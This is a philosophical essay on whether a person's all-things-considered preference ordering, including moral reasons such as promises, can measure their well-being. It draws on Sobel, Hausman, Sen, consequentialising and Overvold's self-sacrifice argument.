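# Can a preference ordering that includes moral reasons measure well-being?

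## Preferences, moral reasons and well-being

A preference ordering is one person's ranking of options from most to least preferred. Economists and many moral philosophers use such rankings to measure well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. This is a problem because people rank options for many reasons, including moral ones. In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, the philosopher David Sobel (1998) asks whether you would rather have 10,000 acres of rain forest preserved or get an important boost to your career. Many people would sincerely choose the forest, but few of them would say that it does more for their own lives than the career boost would. Similarly, rich people who vote for progressive taxes want a more equal distribution of wealth, even though they know they will pay more.

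If someone measures how well these people's lives are going using only their rankings, the forest and the tax will count as gains to the people who wanted them. Whether that is a mistake depends on what a ranking is and what well-being is.

### Rankings

Suppose Ana answers Sobel's question in favour of the forest. Her preference is a comparison, since a person can only prefer a forest to something else, in this case the promotion. It is also her own evaluation, which leaves open which of the two is better in any wider sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* includes both features in its definition of the term.

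Theorists usually also require a preference ordering to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. Real people violate both conditions. Someone may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Someone else may like ice cream more than pie, pie more than cake, and cake more than ice cream. The standard argument against such a cycle is that it costs money. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each trade to a stamp she prefers. She can start with A, trade it for C, then for B, then for A again, and end up with her original stamp and thirty cents less.

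Ana can also rank the same options in several ways at once. She may put the promotion first for income and the forest first for what she thinks the world owes to later generations. Her all-things-considered preference takes into account every reason she gives weight to. Some authors, including the philosopher Daniel Hausman, argue that economists always mean this kind of preference. It matters here because it includes her moral reasons.

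### Utility numbers

A utility function u assigns each option a number so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when Ana prefers A to B. If she ranks the forest first, the promotion second and getting neither third, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or just as well 1,000, 2 and −5. Both sets represent the same order, and neither measures how much more she wants one option than another.

To measure how much more someone prefers one option to another, decision theorists use gambles. Frank Ramsey worked out the idea in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it a standard form in 1944. We assign a utility of 0 to Ana's worst option (neither) and 1 to her best (the forest). We then offer her a choice between the promotion for certain and a gamble with probability p of saving the forest and probability 1 − p of getting neither. If she is indifferent between them when p = 0.4, the utility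 of the promotion is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

The resulting scale works like a temperature scale. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so all the numbers can be multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant. These changes preserve the ratios between differences. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as big as a rise from 20 to 25, and this remains true in Fahrenheit. Similarly, for Ana, the step from nothing to the forest is two and a half times the step from nothing to the promotion in any units.

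The gambles measured how much weight Ana gives to each thing when she decides, not how good each would be for her. She gives weight to the forest for its own sake, so the result doesn't show that saving it would do her two and a half times as much good as the promotion.

Even if Ana cared only about her own life, her utilities might not measure her well-being, because they are derived from her choices under risk. If she dislikes risk itself, she will hold out for a higher p before she gives up the certain promotion, so its utility will rise even though the promotion would do her no more good. The assumption that would close this gap is usually called Bernoulli's hypothesis (Greaves and Lederman 2016, *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*). On this hypothesis, ratios between differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility are ratios between differences in well-being.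 The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark rejected it, arguing that John Harsanyi, who tried to derive utilitarianism from axioms about choice under risk, had not connected his utilities with well-being. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi on the ground that talk of amounts of well-being has no precise quantitative content of its own to check the utilities against. That may be right, and if so, gambles could be a good way to fix the scale. But the forest would still be a problem, because we would still have to determine which of Ana's preferences are about her own good.

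Part of the confusion comes from the word "utility", which once meant pleasure. Around 1900 the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Economists kept the word but changed its meaning, and *Lessons from economics* points out that they now use it in two ways. When they write social welfare as a function of everyone's utilities, W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ), each u stands for how well off a person is. In their theory of choice, utility is the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. Anyone who treats utility in the second sense as utility in the first assumes, perhaps without noticing, that whatever a person prefers is better for that person. Sobel makes the same complaint about decision theorists, who too often leave it unclear whether their utility function stands for well-being or for how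 worthwhile an option is to choose.

### What is good for a person

Well-being is the kind of value people have in mind when they call something good *for* someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral value with the example of a gift to a development charity. The gift may be morally good, and it may be good for the people who receive the help. It might also be good for the donor, since Aristotle thought that virtue benefits the virtuous. But even if it is, "it was a good thing to do" and "it was good for her" are different claims, and someone who wants to measure the donor's well-being needs the second.

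Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Preference-satisfaction theorists (or desire theorists, in a slightly different version) hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Each family faces a standard objection. Hedonists have to explain why most people would refuse to spend their lives plugged into a machine that fed them pleasant illusions. Objective-list theorists are accused of elitism because they seem willing to tell a person that something is good for her when she neither likes nor wants it.

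Preference theories of well-being have trouble with cases like Ana's. On the standard version, which Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a desire is fulfilled if the thing desired happens, even if the person feels nothing and never finds out. Ana wants the forest to survive, but she stopped following the news years ago. If the forest survives and she never hears of it, her preference is still fulfilled, and on the simplest form of the theory her life has gone better.

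The main reason to start from preferences when measuring welfare is that they have observable effects. In 1920, Arthur Pigou, one of the first welfare economists, thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. He proposed to measure these states indirectly, by using money to measure people's desires and aversions. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of desires as welfare itself, rather than as a sign of it.

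Measuring well-being by people's preferences also seems to respect their own judgement. Under Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, the final test of what is good or bad for an individual "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". A measurer who uses each person's own ranking also doesn't have to settle what makes a good life, for example by deciding whether friendship is worth more than knowledge, or defend a list of goods against people who would have chosen a different one.

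These are real advantages, but moral reasons weaken each of them. Ana's choice is observable, but what it reveals is what she would choose, for whatever reason. Sen argued in 1977 that people also choose out of commitment, to a tradition or a moral rule for example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the consequence that preferences cannot be tightly linked to choice and to welfare at the same time. As for respecting Ana's judgement, her judgement was that the forest mattered more. Nobody asked her which option was better for her, and she might have given the other answer. The quarrel about the good life comes back too, in a smaller form, as soon as someone has to sort the preferences that bear on Ana's good from the ones that don't. (A more modest use of preferences, as evidence of what is good for people rather than as what makes it good, escapes some of this.)

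### Inclusive and exclusive accounts

Sobel distinguishes two kinds of preference theory of well-being. On an *inclusive* account, if a person prefers x to y all things considered, for whatever reason, then x makes her life go better than y does. On an *exclusive* account, some of her preferences don't imply this, even when they are rational and informed. An inclusive theorist therefore has to accept that the forest is better for Ana than the promotion. An exclusive theorist can deny it, but must then explain which preferences to leave out.

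In the inclusive view, the forest's survival benefits Ana this much because she cares about it this much. Defenders of the view need not suppose that she secretly wants the forest for her own sake, or that generous people are really after a warm feeling. They can agree that her motive was unselfish, so pointing this out is no objection. A better objection is that the view seems to leave no room for self-sacrifice. Sobel thinks that decision theorists typically hold the inclusive view, at least tacitly, whenever they mean their utilities to measure well-being.

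Nearly all preference theorists correct for ignorance, but this will not settle the matter between the two accounts. Greaves and Lederman give the case of Ahmed, who wants to catch the seven o'clock train. He prefers to leave home at six because he wrongly believes that he must, when half past six would do. No sensible theorist concludes that leaving at six is better for him. Theorists can correct for his mistake by asking what he would prefer if he knew how long the journey takes. But Ana isn't mistaken about anything. She can know everything about rain forests and her career and still choose the forest, so a theorist can use fully informed preferences and still hold the inclusive account.

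### Another meaning of "extended"

An *extended ordering* is one person's preference ranking, including moral reasons. Ana's extended ordering takes into account her promises, her duties and her sense of fairness along with everything else she cares about. The literature already uses "extended preferences" in a different sense, which goes back to Harsanyi.

Harsanyi wanted to compare one person's well-being with another's, which separate preference rankings do not allow. If Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat, we cannot tell from their rankings whether Makena eating meat is better off than Laurence eating fish. Harsanyi therefore enlarged the set of options. Makena now ranks four: being Makena and eating meat, being Makena and eating fish, being Laurence and eating meat, and being Laurence and eating fish. Being each person includes having that person's tastes. Her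 ranking compares the two people because it places both of their situations in a single order.

Harsanyi believed that everyone, once fully informed and rational, would have the same extended preferences, meaning preferences between being one person and being another, so it would not matter whose ranking was used to compare people's well-being. John Broome's *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993) argued that this belief mistakes a cause of preference for an object of preference, and his *Extended preferences* (1998) argued that such preferences cannot ground comparisons between people at all. Greaves and Lederman defend the concept, pointing out that it makes sense to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. But they advise preference theorists to give up the programme, because every way of developing it has at least one of three problems.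 Either the final ranking of lives overrides what people prefer about their own lives, or a great many lives cannot be compared, or the link between what people prefer and what is better for them becomes holistic and ungrounded in a way they find deeply unattractive.

An ordering extended to include moral reasons, like Ana's, is different from one extended to include preferences about being other people. Makena's preferences about being Laurence may involve no moral reasons, and Ana can rank the forest above the promotion without thinking about being anyone else.

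A measurer who starts from Ana's ordering must answer four questions. Can anyone build such an ordering, when some of her moral reasons look more like prohibitions than like things to be weighed? If so, does it show what is good for her? Can it be added to the orderings of other people, who may have morals of their own and may also be the people Ana's morals are about? If all that works, is it what others ought to promote on her behalf?

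## Building an ordering that includes moral reasons

Mara has promised to drive her neighbour to a hospital appointment one afternoon. A client then offers her well-paid work for the same afternoon, and accepting would mean breaking her promise. The work would benefit her more than the drive would, but she thinks she ought to keep her word. To put both considerations into one ordering, a measurer has to list Mara's options, describe what would happen under each, weigh the reasons, and check whether the result is still an ordering.

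### Describing the outcomes

The two options, the drive and the job, are easier to list than to describe. Suppose the measurer records only final results. The job is then a fee for Mara, a missed appointment and an annoyed neighbour. The same results could have come about if Mara's car had failed to start and she had walked to the client's office. Mara doesn't think the two afternoons are equally good, because in one she broke a promise, but an ordering of final results can't rank one above the other.

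Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that people's preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. He called the result alone a *culmination outcome*, and the result together with the process a *comprehensive outcome*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, moral philosophers now similarly tend to count as an act's outcome everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. The breach is then part of the outcome of taking the job, even though it isn't a later effect of taking it.

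It is hard to know where such a description should stop. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much he had for dinner, whether he is on a diet and whether the ice cream is likely to drip on his suit. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, concludes from this example that only preferences between complete states of the world could satisfy the economists' axioms. Nobody can write down a complete state of the world, so a measurer includes only what would change the person's ranking. For Mara, that means at least the act and who performs it.

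### Weighing the promise

Suppose the drive gives Mara 4 units of her own good and the job gives her 10. Breaking the promise carries a penalty of 8, which stands for the weight she gives it when she decides.

| Option | Her own good | Penalty for the breach | Extended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive the neighbour | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Take the job and break the promise | 10 | 8 | 2 |

She keeps her promise, because 4 is more than 2.

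Mara is unlikely to know that her promise weighs 8, but a measurer can work it out from gambles, as with Ana's forest. Suppose the job might finish in time for the drive. Mara gets 10 units from the afternoon either way, but with probability p the job overruns and she lets her neighbour down. The expected score of the job is now 10 − 8p, and she prefers it to the drive if

10 − 8p > 4, that is, if p < 0.75.

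So Mara takes the job if the chance of a breach is 50 percent and turns it down if the chance is 90 percent. If she is indifferent at p = 0.75, the penalty is 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8. If she had been indifferent at 0.6, it would have been 10. Because the penalty is finite, she would take a job that was certain to break the promise if it were worth more than 12 units to her.

Because every option has a number, Mara's ranking is complete and transitive. The remaining test, continuity, requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between them. Let A be the job with the promise kept (10), B the drive (4) and C the job with the promise broken (2). She prefers the gamble to the drive if the chance of C is below 75 percent, and the drive to the gamble if it is above.

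A real person would do less well. Hausman thinks a complete and transitive ranking of all the complicated options people face would be "a remarkable intellectual achievement". He treats the axioms as idealisations that are close enough to the truth when there are few options and the context is limited. Mara's options for one afternoon may meet these conditions, though her options over a whole life do not.

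### Promises that nothing can outweigh

Some people think that certain acts are wrong whatever the benefits. Suppose Mara regards breaking her promise this way and won't accept any risk of it for money. If she knows what will happen, a number can still represent her view, since any penalty above 6 ranks the drive above the job. But no finite penalty can represent her view under risk. With a penalty of K, she would take the job whenever the probability p of breaking her promise is below 6/K, which is above zero however large K is. Even with a penalty of six million, she would accept a risk just under one in a million.

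Her preferences violate the continuity axiom, though they can be complete and transitive. She still prefers the job with the promise kept to the drive, and the drive to the job with the promise broken. But she doesn't prefer any gamble between the best and the worst of these to the drive, however small the chance of the worst.

One possible repair is an infinite penalty. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes an absolute constraint against lying in roughly this way, as infinite disvalue that each agent assigns to her own lies. Taken literally, an infinite penalty makes a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the promise exactly as bad as breaking it for certain, because any chance of an infinite loss has an expected value of minus infinity. The philosopher James Dreier, whom Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*, instead gives the forbidden act a "lexically prior negative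 weight". Mara then compares two options by their chance of a breach, and considers her own good only if the chances are equal. Representing this ordering takes two numbers in a fixed order for each option, whereas an ordinary utility function uses one.

Lexical priority matches the literal meaning of an absolute constraint, but probably not what most people mean by one. Mara might forget the appointment even if she turns the job down, and the chance of that is never quite zero. If she always compared the chances of a breach first, she would give up any amount of her own good to make the chance slightly smaller, for instance by staying up all night to set a tenth alarm. She may mean instead that she won't accept a risk above some threshold, say 5 percent. A threshold is less demanding, but it would lead her to accept either of two jobs that each carry an independent 4 percent risk of breaking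 a promise, yet refuse the two together, because their combined risk is about 7.8 percent.

### Whose act, and when

Many people believe that it is wrong to kill one person even if this would stop someone else from killing two. Counting each killing as a very bad part of an outcome does not capture this view, because two killings are then worse than one, and the ordering ranks killing the one as better. Robert Nozick called this kind of theory a "utilitarianism of rights" and objected that it treats violations of rights as something to minimise, when a right is supposed to limit what each of us may do.

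The same difficulty arises for promises. Abe can keep his promise, or he can break it, which would prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal, and a bystander has no good reason to prefer that Abe keep his. Most people nevertheless think that Abe should keep it. To account for this, philosophers usually let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is doing the ranking. Abe ranks the outcome in which he breaks his promise below the outcome in which Bert and Carl break theirs, because he has a special responsibility for what he does.

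Brown argues that no shared ranking can represent a constraint against violating rights. In one possible world you violate someone's rights and I violate nobody's, and in another our roles are reversed. If each of us must avoid violating rights, I have to choose the world in which you do it and you have to choose the world in which I do it, so a single ranking would have to place each world above the other. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, disagrees that such constraints require values that differ from person to person. This dispute hardly matters for Mara's ordering, since a preference ordering belongs to one person.

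Sometimes even that isn't enough. Suppose Abe can kill one person today and thereby prevent himself from killing two people tomorrow, perhaps because he has planted a bomb that he can't reach any other way. All three killings would be his, so a ranking based on how many people he kills favours killing today. If the ban applies here too, his ranking has to depend on the time as well as the person, and give more weight to what he would do now than to what he would do later. Those weights change from one day to the next, so a measurer who interviews him on two different days may get two different rankings of the same week, although he hasn't changed his mind about anything. His preferences then aren't stable over the relevant period, which Hausman lists among the things economists assume about preferences.

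### Consequentialising and its limits

Moral philosophers call this kind of construction *consequentialising*. On the simplest version of consequentialism, an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialise a theory that rejects this, a philosopher looks for a ranking of outcomes on which the best outcome always comes from an act the theory permits. Dreier's method is to count whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory as part of the act's consequences. For example, someone who thinks people should obey the Ten Commandments can rank every outcome in which the agent obeys them above every outcome in which she breaks one.

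Philosophers build such orderings for different reasons. Douglas Portmore wants a better moral theory, one that keeps the appeal of consequentialism without requiring people to do things that seem plainly wrong. He is willing to revise some verdicts about what is right if the ranking they require is implausible. Dreier thinks that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar wants to apply decision theory to moral duties when people don't know what will happen. Someone measuring Mara's preferences has a purpose close to Lazar's, and can accept the limitation that comes with it, that the ranking may match the verdicts without explaining them. W. D. Ross and others objected that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong, so the badness can't explain the wrongness. Mara's penalty is open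 to the same objection, since she gives the breach a weight of 8 because she thinks it would be wrong.

Dreier and some others suggest that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart. Brown denies it. He represents a theory by the options it permits in every possible choice, and calls it consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds whose top options are always the permitted ones. He then proves that a theory meets this definition exactly when it satisfies three conditions:

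- *Agent neutrality*: whoever faces a given set of options, the same ones are permissible.
- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one option is always permissible.
- *Dominance*: if x is permissible and y is not when both are available, then y is never permissible when x is available.

Constraints on killing violate agent neutrality, as the pair of worlds above shows. But Brown needs this condition only to extend a ranking from one agent to everyone else. Someone who wants only Mara's ordering can drop it, but still has to check whether the other two conditions hold.

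Someone with absolute constraints can face moral dilemmas. If Mara has promised to be in two places at four o'clock and believes that breaking a promise is always wrong, then on her view every option is wrong. A complete and transitive ranking of a finite list always has something at the top, so it can't represent this belief. Martin Peterson proposed a circular ranking, in which every option has another above it, but such a ranking isn't transitive. Dreier replies that a theory with such dilemmas isn't plausible. He may be right about moral theories, but anyone measuring well-being has to deal with people who hold implausible ones. Whatever Mara does at four o'clock, an ordering built from her choices will put it at the top, as if she had found it acceptable.

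Dominance fails for theories that permit less than the best option. Suppose a theory permits any option that yields at least 80 percent of the highest total well-being available. If the options yield 120, 100 and 80, the theory permits the first two and forbids the third. If the option worth 120 is replaced by one worth 60, the theory permits both the option worth 100 and the one worth 80. No fixed ranking can produce both results, because it would have to rank the option worth 100 above the one worth 80 in the first case and level with it in the second.

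Permissions to sacrifice oneself cause similar trouble. Ted Sider proposed that an act is right if it is best for everyone in total, or best for everyone except the agent. Let (1, 0) stand for an outcome that gives Mara one unit and her neighbour none. If Mara can choose between (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), she may choose (0, 1) but not (1, 0). If (1, 1) is unavailable, she may choose either of the other two. This is probably roughly the view of many people who are generous without thinking they have to be.

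### Choices that depend on the menu

Politeness can make a person's choices impossible to fit to a single ordering of the options. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, use Sen's example of a dinner guest who is too polite to take the largest slice of cake. If she is offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium or the small one. If the large slice is gone, the medium slice is the largest, and she may take only the small one. A ranking of slices would have to make medium and small equal to fit her first choice, and place small above medium to fit her second.

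One response is to describe every option together with its whole menu, so that "the medium slice when there is a large one" and "the medium slice when there isn't" are different options. Each option then appears on only one menu, so a ranking can fit any set of choices, including absurd ones. Dietrich and List object that such a ranking is only a cumbersome way of listing the choices again. It also wouldn't help predict what the guest will choose from a menu she hasn't seen before.

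Adding less to the description works better. "Taking the largest slice on offer" is a feature that can appear on many menus, and it is also the guest's reason for holding back. Dietrich and List use features of this kind in their own alternative, which represents a moral theory by stating which properties matter in each context and which sets of properties outweigh which. For the cake, the only property that matters is being the largest slice on offer, and an option without it ranks above an option with it. This both fits and explains the guest's two choices. It suggests that anyone building an extended ordering should add to an option's description only what the person would give as a reason. Hausman's case of someone who prefers bread to cereal only when there is butter easily satisfies this rule.

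### Preferences and commitments

All this assumes that Mara's preferences take her promise into account. Hausman thinks they must, because he takes preferences in economics to be *total subjective comparative evaluations*. They are subjective because they rank options as the person understands them, and total because everything that influences her choices, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do, does so through her preferences. His argument starts from economists' use of preferences to explain and predict choices. If Mara's preferences left out her promise, an economist who knew all of them would predict that she takes the job.

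Erik Angner rejects this account. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), he argues that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. According to Hausman's summary, he also objects that the account commits economists to an implausible psychology, in which people form their preferences by combining many partial judgements. Hausman grants that some of his wording invited this reading. He replies that by "evaluation" he means only a ranking that influences choice. The ranking may come from careful thought or from a whim, and economists don't need a theory of its source.

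Hausman reports Johanna Thoma's objection that ordinary people's preferences are too coarse for decision theory. Thoma drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste better, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Decision theory needs options that include all such details, but people don't have mental attitudes towards options that detailed. Thoma would therefore identify preferences with actual or hypothetical choices. Hausman answers that choices are no more detailed, since all anyone sees is that she drinks coffee one day and tea the next. In an example he takes from Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both go to the Bella Napoli pizzeria, Vincent because he prefers it and Tony because he wrongly believes that the Vesuvio is closed. We can't tell what Tony prefers from where he eats unless we know what he believes. Hausman thinks that a hypothetical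 choice, understood as a disposition to choose something if one believed it was available, is itself a mental preference.

He seems to have the stronger argument, but the dispute matters little in Mara's case, because her promise affects her preferences whether they are evaluations or choices. On Sen's view, the promise might not affect her preferences.

Sen distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. If Mara feels sympathy for her neighbour, her own welfare depends on his, so she is worse off when he is disappointed. If she acts from commitment, she does what she thinks is right, whatever the effect on her own welfare. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, note that his argument against the usual theory of rational choice depends on separating both from narrow self-interest. Sen believed commitment can lead people to choose against their preferences. His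 example is a passenger in a window seat who lowers the shade so that his neighbour can play a silly computer game. On Hausman's account, a passenger who accepts the rules of courtesy prefers, all things considered, to lower it. Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, finds this hard to believe, because the passenger knows what his options are and it sounds wrong to say that he preferred the shade down.

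Hausman has a stronger argument from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet some people cooperate. If the payoffs leave out the players' moral reasons, game theorists can't predict from the game what the players will do. Lehtinen agrees that payoffs should include everything that moves the players, but he points out that preferences and beliefs don't determine a game's outcome without a *solution concept*, a rule for deriving what players will do from their payoffs. Commitment could in principle be part of that rule, though he doubts that anyone could formalise it well.

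Part of the disagreement is about what "maximising" means. *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016) argues that commitments are compatible with maximisation, provided that maximising only means pursuing the ends that seem best on reflection. Mara can then both maximise her extended score and act from commitment. But Sen also worried about using one ordering for too many purposes. In a passage from 1977 that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he complains that economists give a person one ordering and expect it to reflect that person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think should be done and describe what they actually do. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he proposed a richer structure with *metarankings*, or rankings of rankings. Mara might have one ordering for her own interests and another for her duties, and rank acting on her duties higher.

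Hausman defends a single ordering, but he agrees with this complaint to some extent, since he too denies that whatever a person prefers is better for that person.

### What the scores leave open

Suppose Mara passes every test. Her choices are consistent, she is indifferent to the gamble at exactly 75 percent, and a utility function with the values 10, 4 and 2 predicts what she does under any other risk. This would show that her moral reasons work like weights in her choices, and how heavy they are compared with the other things she cares about.

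The ordering doesn't show where the 8 units came from. The table listed them as a moral penalty and counted all 10 units from the job as Mara's own good, but the gambles established only that the job with the promise broken scores 8 less than the job with the promise kept. Mara might feel so guilty about her neighbour that breaking the promise lowers her well-being by 8 units. Taking the job would then leave her at 2, and keeping the promise would be better for her, at 4. Or she might feel no guilt and keep her word only because she thinks she should. Taking the job would then leave her at 10, and keeping the promise would leave her 6 units worse off. If guilt accounts for 5 of the 8 units and duty for the other 3, taking the job would leave her at 5, and keeping the promise would leave her 1 unit worse off.

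She makes the same choices at every level of risk in all three cases, so we can't distinguish the cases by offering her more gambles over these outcomes. Anyone who takes her score of 2 as her welfare has assumed that it was all guilt, and has made her self-interested by definition.

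## Checking whether the ordering shows what is good for the person

If Mara's extended scores measure her welfare, keeping her promise is better for her than taking the job, by 4 to 2, whether or not she would have felt guilty about breaking it. On this view, whatever an informed person ranks highest is best for that person, so nobody can knowingly choose something worse for themselves. Mark Overvold (1980) argued in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* that this makes self-sacrifice impossible. He took this as a reason to reject any account that equates self-interest with what a person most wants to do.

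### The father and the insurance policy

Overvold's example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college. He isn't rich, but he has a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons complete their education and lead happy lives. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, adds that if the father hadn't killed himself, his sons would have had decent, though less happy, lives. The father would have felt guilty from time to time, but he would have got over it and lived a long and satisfying life.

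Most people would say that the father gave up a good life for his sons. Someone who holds the inclusive account can't say this, because of the following argument:

1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, knows what it will cost, and could have done something else that would have been better for them.
2. When people act voluntarily, they do what they most prefer, all things considered.
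3. If a person knows the relevant facts, whatever they most prefer, all things considered, is best for them.
4. So a voluntary and informed act is always best for the person who does it (from 2 and 3).
5. So no act is a self-sacrifice (from 1 and 4).

Premise 3 is the inclusive account with a requirement of full information. If the father did sacrifice himself, the conclusion is false, and anyone who accepts the other two premises has to give up premise 3.

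An obvious objection to premise 2 is that people sometimes act from duty rather than because they want to. Overvold replies that he uses "want" for anything that moves a person to act, including a sense of duty. An all-things-considered preference is just as broad, so the objection doesn't help someone who measures welfare with an extended ordering.

Premise 1 excludes some acts that look like sacrifices. If a man would feel so guilty about not giving to charity that he would end up worse off, Heathwood doesn't think he sacrifices anything by giving. The same is true of Mara if guilt over breaking her promise would lower her well-being by 8 units. Connie Rosati would reject the premise. *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell 2023) explains that, on her view, self-sacrifice is the loss of part of oneself, such as one's physical integrity or a central project, and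 need not lower well-being. Mariqueo-Russell objects with the case of a donor who gives a kidney to a stranger, who turns out to be a billionaire and rewards him with a large share of his fortune. The donor has lost part of his body but is much better off, and it seems odd to call this a sacrifice. Rosati's definition wouldn't help someone measuring well-being anyway, because the inclusive account would still imply that the father did better by dying, whatever we call his act.

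More information would have corrected Ahmed's ranking of train times, but it doesn't help in the father's case. He already knows how both of his possible lives would go, and Heathwood stipulates that the father has them vividly in mind when he chooses. Overvold aimed his argument at a theory Richard Brandt had defended in 1972, which already required full information.

The problem also arises in cases that don't involve death. Mariqueo-Russell cites Stephen Darwall's example of Sheila, who has a degenerative disease that will leave her with severe memory loss unless she buys a fairly cheap drug. She would rather spend the money on rebuilding a war-ravaged city. If she does, the inclusive account implies that losing her memory was part of the best life available to her.

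### Egoism by definition

Sen made a similar complaint three years before Overvold. In *Rational Fools*, he used the name "definitional egoism" for economists' practice of treating anyone who chooses consistently as maximising their own utility. By that standard, a miser and a saint who both choose consistently count as equally good at pursuing their own interests.

Definitional egoism is easy to confuse with psychological egoism, the claim that people always act from selfish motives. Evidence could refute psychological egoism. For instance, we might find someone who gives away money in secret and expects nothing in return, not even a good feeling. Such a discovery couldn't refute definitional egoism, because she preferred to give, which makes giving best for her by definition, whatever her motives.

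Thomas Schwartz, who independently reached much the same objection as Overvold, wrote in 1982 that the preference theory amounts to a form of psychological egoism, on which everyone ultimately seeks only their own good. This is unfair to the inclusive theorist, who can agree that the father was thinking only of his sons. L. W. Sumner was more careful in 1996, describing the result as a weaker kind of egoism, on which a person who does what they most want necessarily does what is best for them. The inclusive theorist does have to accept this weaker claim, which is still implausible. It implies that the father's life went as well as it could have, and so that he bore no loss for which his sons owe him thanks.

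Brandt had given up his theory by 1979, and in 1982 he credited Overvold with the point that a person must have some desires that it is not in their self-interest to satisfy. By the time of *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (Brandt 1991), he had rejected desire theories of well-being entirely and held that an event is good for a person to the extent that it brings them gratification, provided that they would still feel it if they were fully informed. A theory of this kind can handle the case of the father, who cared about his sons' schooling far more than it could gratify him. Sobel points out that hedonists can say something similar, because they can allow that things other than our own pleasure matter to us without being part of our well-being.

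### Counting desires within a life

Heathwood thinks desire theorists can answer Overvold without leaving out any desires. He distinguishes two theories that philosophers often fail to separate. According to *Life Preferentism*, one life is better for a person than another if and only if the person prefers it or, in the idealised version, would prefer it if fully and vividly informed. According to *Desire Satisfactionism*, one life is better for a person if and only if it contains a greater balance of desire satisfaction over frustration than the other.

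To apply Desire Satisfactionism, we go through each life and add up the occasions when the person gets what they want, giving more weight to stronger desires. Then we subtract the occasions when they don't. Desires for other people's success count along with desires for one's own. The person's preference between whole lives has no special role.

Heathwood gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the father's desire for his sons' schooling has a strength of 100, and the other satisfactions of the longer life are worth 300 on balance. If he dies, his desire for the schooling is satisfied and he gets nothing else, for a score of +100. If he lives, he gets the 300 but that desire is frustrated, for a score of 300 − 100 = +200. The longer life is better for him by 100, so his death is a sacrifice, even though he prefers it.

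| Strength of the desire for the schooling | Early death | Longer life | Better for the father |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +100 | +200 | Longer life |
| 250 | +250 | +50 | Early death |

If the father's desire for the schooling has a strength of 250, dying is no longer a sacrifice. The two lives are equally good at a strength of 150, and above that the father does best by dying. This is uncomfortable, since Overvold's father wants the schooling more than anything else. If two fathers have equally pleasant decades ahead of them, the more devoted one loses less by giving them up, and may lose nothing. Heathwood can reply that he only needed to show that self-sacrifice is possible, and that we can imagine as many satisfactions in the longer life as we like. That is a good answer to Overvold, who claimed self-sacrifice was impossible, but it helps less if we want to measure how much a particular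 father gave up.

The result also depends on whether people can benefit from events after their death, since the eldest son starts college four years after the father dies. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) examines cases of this kind, in which a person wants something but it happens when they no longer want it. If fulfilling a desire benefits a person only while they still have it, the early death scores 0 instead of +250, and the longer life, at +50, is again better. The sacrifice then disappears only if the desire has a strength above 300.

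According to Heathwood, the father could know that the longer life would satisfy more of his desires and still prefer the other one, because people can know what they will want in the future without being moved by it now. Someone may put off going to the dentist while knowing that they will regret it. This doesn't always involve weakness of will. Suppose an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two options. She can have a life of decadence that she will enjoy, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. Or she can have a life of toil that she will hate, while everyone else flourishes and she doesn't care. The first option would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the second because she is benevolent now.

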